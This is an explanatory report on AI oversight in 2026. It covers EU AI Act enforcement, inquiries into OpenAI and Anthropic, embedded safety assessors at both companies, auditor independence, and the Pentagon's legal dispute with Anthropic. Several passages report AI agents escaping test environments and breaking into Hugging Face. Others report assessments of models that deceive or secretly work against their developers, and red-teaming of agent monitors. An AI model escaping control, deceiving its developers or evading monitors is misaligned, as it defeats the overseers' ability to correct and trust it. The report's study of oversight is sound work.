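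Other social obligations apply more to products than to the models behind them. Since August, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity has generally had to label it. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

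Labels solve only part of the problem. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI can be persuasive even when people know they are talking to a chatbot (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

### How the AI Office deals with companies

The AI Office's methods resemble the enforcement pyramid, in which officials begin with persuasion and keep harsher measures in reserve.

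1. Officials talk to the company about its risks and how it handles them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page, calls these talks the AI Office's "first tool of choice".
2. They send a formal request for information. If the company doesn't answer, they can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.
3. They evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it.
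4. The Commission can order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes well beyond the voluntary access that American and British testers depend on. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect in August, lets evaluators demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. They can get the same access as the company's own employees, and sometimes more. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what evaluators do, which should make it harder for the company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

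When the Commission chooses outside experts, it considers whether they have had a contract with the company or another developer in the previous 12 months. This helps guard against industry capture, but could rule out some of the people who know frontier models best.

Companies also have some protection. Before fining one, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In an emergency, the Commission can act faster and may keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. But developers don't need approval to release a model, so officials have to notice the danger in time.

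The EU can impose much larger fines than California. The executives who skipped a safety test to beat a rival risked at most $2 million in California, but the EU could fine a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. Even so, if the AI Office caught only one violation in ten, the expected fine would be at most €30 million, about one day's turnover, which an executive might accept for a few weeks' lead.

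Detection is therefore very important, but the AI Office is small. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

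The AI Office has opened confidential channels for employees of AI companies, and for businesses that build products on those companies' models, to report problems. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot malfunctions after an update may notice the fault before any official does. The office can also ask a panel of 60 independent scientists for advice.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

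The agent intrusions in the summer of 2026 were the AI Office's first big test. It sent its first formal requests in late August, to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators got, and how developers monitored models after release. She didn't name the companies.

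OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the intrusions. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they might be delayed until January. The Commission said it had only requested information so far and was still assessing the replies.

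The companies may have a good legal defence. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the act doesn't apply to the escapes. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

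The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act seems to use that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so the agents' accidental escape may not count. The Commission can also point out that developers have to notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. That duty would make little sense if the act covered nothing that happened before release. The code's incident rules also apply throughout a model's life, although a voluntary code can't extend the law.

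The answer may depend on whether the model that caused the damage was already on sale in Europe. If it was, the intrusion would be hard to call pre-market research. The companies' argument looks much stronger for an unreleased model. If they win, the EU's rules could leave accidents during development uncovered, as the American testing framework does.

### Did the industry weaken the code?

Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that developers had too much influence over the code. The developers got separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Virkkunen's appeal to companies to sign: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." A critic could read this as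 an admission that the developers had too much influence.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, measurable targets for judging whether a company has kept a commitment. The experts leading the drafting said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The third draft had 18 commitments and the final code has 12, though part of the reduction came from merging and reorganising them.

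It's difficult to say how much protection the public lost when the code left out numerical targets. A target would have made it easier to catch a company that did too little, but researchers don't agree on how to measure a model's safety, and a bad target could have rewarded the wrong work. Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's partial signature suggest that the code still commits companies to things they would rather not do. Without targets, more depends on the AI Office, whose staff must judge whether a company's reasoning is good enough.

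### The burden on European firms

European businesses have complained that the act is too burdensome. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause important parts of it for two years. Mistral's chief executive joined the appeal, but the company agreed to sign the code about a week later.

The EU granted part of the request. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed to August 2028. The duties of general-purpose model providers stayed in force.

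At least nine of the code's 21 full signatories are European, so its demands evidently didn't deter them. The safety chapter barely affects most of them because it covers only a few very advanced models. The maximum fine looks harsher for small firms. It is never below €15 million, so a start-up could in theory owe more than it earns in a year, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

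The act can help the many European firms that buy models instead of training them. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model needs to know the model's limits, and the developer now has to tell the company what they are. After the Hugging Face hack, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained about Europe's "silence", not about too much regulation.

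The act also offers small companies **regulatory sandboxes**, in which they can develop and test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. For example, a start-up with a tool for sorting job applications could agree on a plan with its national authority and try the tool on real applications. Officials would help the start-up check the tool for discrimination and explain what the law requires. The start-up would then get a report it could use as evidence of compliance.

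A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't face fines under the act for mistakes it makes in the sandbox, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms. Airline pilots who report honest mistakes get similar protection.

Each EU country originally had to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2027. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025, and later published practical guides that drew on the work. The guides are useful for other companies, but they don't show that the products became safer. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so participants are preparing for rules that nobody can yet enforce against them.

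Sandboxes are of little use to frontier developers. OpenAI doesn't need a national authority's help to understand the act, and few authorities could supervise the training of its models. The sandboxes are better suited to the many firms that turn those models into products.

### Does the threat of punishment make cooperation credible?

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic offer some early evidence that the power to fine helps a regulator get information from AI companies. Both companies cooperated voluntarily, but their documents didn't satisfy the AI Office. They then answered formal requests that carried the threat of a fine. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows how much better the second set of answers was, but American officials working under a voluntary agreement could not have made that threat.

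The Commission had not fined any developer under these rules by early December 2026, so companies can't be sure it will use its strongest powers. In July, researchers and campaign groups had urged it to enforce the rules "with confidence and resolve", because they thought the credibility of the whole system depended on penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped make the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

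American pressure makes the AI Act harder to enforce. When the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the leading developers are American, so almost any large fine under the AI Act could start a trade dispute. A developer that expects its government to step in has less reason to fear the Commission. It can also keep a model out of Europe if it can do without European customers.

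The Commission may be able to settle some cases without a fine. A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as tighter controls on its test environments, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. Like the White House pledges, such a settlement would let the company propose its own remedy, but the company would face a penalty for breaking its commitments.

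## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Embedded assessors work inside an AI company, ideally with close to an employee's access, so they can see how a model behaves during training and how the company responds. In his September plan, Amodei described embedding them as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The European Commission can legally demand as much access to a developer's models as the company's own employees have. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have let in a few outsiders by agreement.

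### Examiners inside the banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, stations examiners at the largest ones all year. The examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and question the staff who make loans and trades. The banks have to show them their records. If the examiners find a problem, they can tell the bank to fix it, and the agency can follow up with formal orders and fines.

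Close supervision seems to make banks safer. In a 2020 study, the economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, another bank supervisor. Each of the Fed's regional offices pays most attention to the largest banks in its district, so a medium-sized bank gets more scrutiny if its neighbours are small. The closely watched banks made less risky loans, had steadier profits and grew just as fast as the others. All three economists worked for the New York Fed, which has an interest in showing that supervision works.

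Examiners have also missed large problems at banks where they worked on site. In 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complicated bets while dozens of OCC examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had left important information out of its reports to the OCC, and that examiners hadn't followed up on signs that traders were breaking risk limits. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, examiners noticed serious weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 unresolved warnings, three times the average for similar banks, and concluded that supervisors had not forced the bank to act.

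Some bank supervision has looked like regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision. He described a staff that deferred to the banks and was afraid to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said she was dismissed because she had refused to soften a finding about the bank's handling of conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit before trial. Regulators rotate examiners to try to keep them from getting too friendly with a bank, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before they take a job at a bank they supervised.

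Stockbrokers have a private supervisor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its member firms fund it, but it can fine or expel them. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, missed the fraud too, so regulatory capture may not explain the failure, even though Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board.

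### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why it wants to work inside AI companies. Tests of a finished model come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face hack, and they miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of a model. Apollo hoped to get this kind of work itself, but its argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

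Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from the non-profit evaluator METR employee-like access. The six METR staff have desks and computers at the company and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works on more limited terms with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

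The lack of a veto is a real change. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review discloses that Anthropic could have blocked its publication entirely. Anthropic allowed it to be published and made no redactions.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce will mainly look for misbehaviour by models. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor its training.

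| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Six people with access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with possible redactions |
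| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | One report, with possible redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
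| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Monitoring and fixing problems in training | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

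Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor over lunch that the company switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, perhaps from computer logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and may also improve the report. But if the engineer isn't on a list of approved employees, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an engineer worried about her manager may keep quiet.

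Transluce's terms leave a different gap, because it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may publish results only about released models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but not the public.

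Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that a model is not ready for release, a delay of a few weeks might mean that the public reads about it after the launch.

None of these assessors can stop a release, and no American law requires either company to keep them. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire automatically, although Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Amodei described the access at Anthropic as ongoing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A company that dismissed its assessors would attract bad publicity and would still need an outside auditor under the Joint Commitment it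 signed, but it could choose a less demanding one.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

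The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a large speed-up as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. METR would have had little basis for challenging the public report without access to the private one.

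METR also made its own estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Because most of this work came before the October announcement, it shows what assessors can achieve with deep access but doesn't test the newest terms.

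The assessors concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main calculation, which combined many benchmarks into one score, gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

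Inside access let METR include unreleased models, which made it much harder to argue that ability had made one big jump with no lasting change in pace. People who looked only at released models could still argue that. Access also let METR compare what employees believed with what the company achieved. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but models were improving only about twice as fast. This may be because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the computers to run it.

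But readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

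Anthropic's reason is fairly good. If the report had explained how to double the speed of AI research, it would have intensified the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the best evidence of whether AI development is becoming dangerously fast will often be the evidence rivals most want. Officials could read the full version without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the proposal in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

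Anthropic announced on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, that it had met the warning threshold. In its amended securities filing, the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, though Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

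### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the three researchers' letter said he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage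 others from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had shared or with whom (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

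Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee could mishandle them even with good intentions. But an employee who helps an assessor has to discuss sensitive matters, and she will be less forthcoming if she could be fired for a misjudgement. OpenAI's approved lists, introduced in November, make the rules clearer, mostly by restricting who may talk. A better rule might protect anyone who shares information in good faith with an assessor who is bound to keep it confidential. California's protections for safety employees who report dangers do not mention private assessors.

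### Auditors hired by the company

Under the Joint Commitment, each company picks its own auditor. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to avoid upsetting the client. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work.

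The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who published the results in 2013, arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and their readings were occasionally checked. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most.

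METR avoids part of the conflict of interest because it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. But Gyges notes that METR admits some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which is evidence against the harshest version of his criticism. Goodfire's independence looks more doubtful, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire writes its reports mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

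Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly points out that the Joint Commitment doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then certify them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an official body confirms an auditor's competence. Her own firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so such rules would probably bring it business. They could also exclude small research groups that know more about frontier models but have never sought accreditation.

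It isn't clear what an accredited auditor would check. Accounting rules took decades to develop, and AI assessors are still partly inventing theirs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather companies published their evidence so that researchers could work out the standards.

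Few groups have the skills to assess AI companies from the inside, so one assessor may work for several rivals and could leak information between them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in those months in which METR examined the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A careless remark to one company could reveal another's plans, and an assessor who passed on release dates could help the companies collude. Information could also be stolen from an assessor. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. But an assessor who works with every developer is also well placed to tell each of them whether its rivals are being careful, which is what players in a stag hunt need to know.

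### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would come closest to the banking model, since a developer couldn't send the evaluators away. According to Transformer's comparison of the federal bills, the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR is right about the pace of AI progress, Anthropic could in that time make as much progress on well-specified tasks as it used to make in three years.

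Government evaluators don't depend on developers for revenue, but they do answer to politicians. The troubles at CAISSI, which lost two directors in 2026, show how easily answering to politicians can disrupt their work. Evaluators who hope for a job at a developer also have a conflict of interest. Developers can pay far more than the government, which makes it hard to recruit and keep people with the right skills. Few people know how to find deception in a frontier model, whereas a banking supervisor can train an economics graduate to examine loans.

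Secrets might be safer with officials than with private assessors, because federal employees who disclose trade secrets without permission commit a crime. Evaluators could also compare companies without asking them to share anything with each other. But a single agency holding every American developer's secrets would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a middle way in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets a required result, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Developers must buy supervision from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws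 the licences of those that fail.

The proposal's main strength is expertise, since private regulators can pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for a new law. Rival developers could also choose different regulators, which would reduce the risk of confidential information leaking between them.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem, because a developer can shop around for a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. Even public supervisors differ in strictness. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners, and Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. If those banks could always choose their examiner, many would probably choose the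 state one.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That could work for common harms, such as chatbots that give bad medical advice, because officials can count them. But catastrophes are so rare that a lax regulator could look as good as a strict one for years. Private regulators would also have very few clients. If six developers shared three regulators, each would have two clients on average, and a regulator that angered one could lose half its income.

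California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. In its original form, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year. A legal defence would give companies a good reason to take part, but they would also have reason to choose whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy.

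The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to combine the three approaches. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public agency could assign each of them a licensed assessor, and officials could read the unredacted reports. Assessors would keep their skills and private salaries but would no longer depend on pleasing a client. Congress would have to set this up by law, and the agency would need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad assessment.

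## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

When a government buys AI, it can specify in the contract what the model must do, and the developer can prohibit some uses. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two have been in court since March.

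### From contract talks to a blacklist

The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between the two sides. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce the ban because it could neither see what the military asked Claude nor switch the model off.

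That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

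Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

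About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides didn't reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

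### What each legal tool allows

| Tool | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract terms** | Insist on a clause and buy elsewhere if the company refuses | Bind only companies that want the contract |
| **Section 3252**, a procurement law from 2010 | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Doesn't cover other agencies or contractors' unrelated business |
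| **Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act** of 2018 | Exclude a supplier's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including those that reach it through contractors | A ban across the government needs orders from other officials too |
| **Defense Production Act** | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | Unclear whether it can make a company drop its terms of use |

Suppose a manufacturer builds radar for the Air Force and also uses Claude to answer emails from customers of its civilian business. The supply-chain laws allow the government to keep Claude out of the radar, but not to stop the company from using it for the emails. Hegseth's announcement would have forbidden both uses. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised such a broad order.

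Trump's order to all agencies had a similar problem. Lawfare explains that a government-wide ban under the 2018 act would require separate orders from the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence, issued after notifying the company and giving it a chance to respond. There was no sign that either official had issued one.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act's power to compel companies, but he never carried out the threat. The act also allows voluntary agreements between competitors, which AI companies might use for joint safety work.

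### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon relied on both supply-chain laws, and challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

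The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, although its regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it didn't have the access to do this, the government argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could attempt the same thing, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

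The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had raised no security concern about the company until the dispute became public.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The case depended largely on how to read the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas Section 3252 refers to "an adversary". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s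 “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. That could affect many companies, because software licences routinely restrict what customers may do. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

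The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

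On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, Morse writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

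### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow the models to be used for "all lawful purposes" but bar them from independently directing autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would keep running its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

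xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from several companies, including Google and Microsoft, on its classified networks. Court documents also showed OpenAI and other rivals preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the civilian government, TechSpot reports.

In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". That seems too harsh a description of the surveillance terms, since OpenAI's revised wording is fairly close to Anthropic's. His criticism is more convincing on weapons, because OpenAI's limit depends on Pentagon policy and Anthropic's does not. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

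Anthropic held to its principle but could not stop the military from using other companies' models in ways it had refused to allow. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's stand may still have influenced the terms its rivals got. OpenAI's surveillance clause came after critics had compared OpenAI's deal with Anthropic's position, though nobody outside the negotiations can be sure why the Pentagon accepted the clause.

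Losing a contract is a normal risk of refusing a customer's terms, but the other measures threatened to cost Anthropic far more than the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The harm turned out to be smaller, at least partly because Lin blocked the measures within a month.

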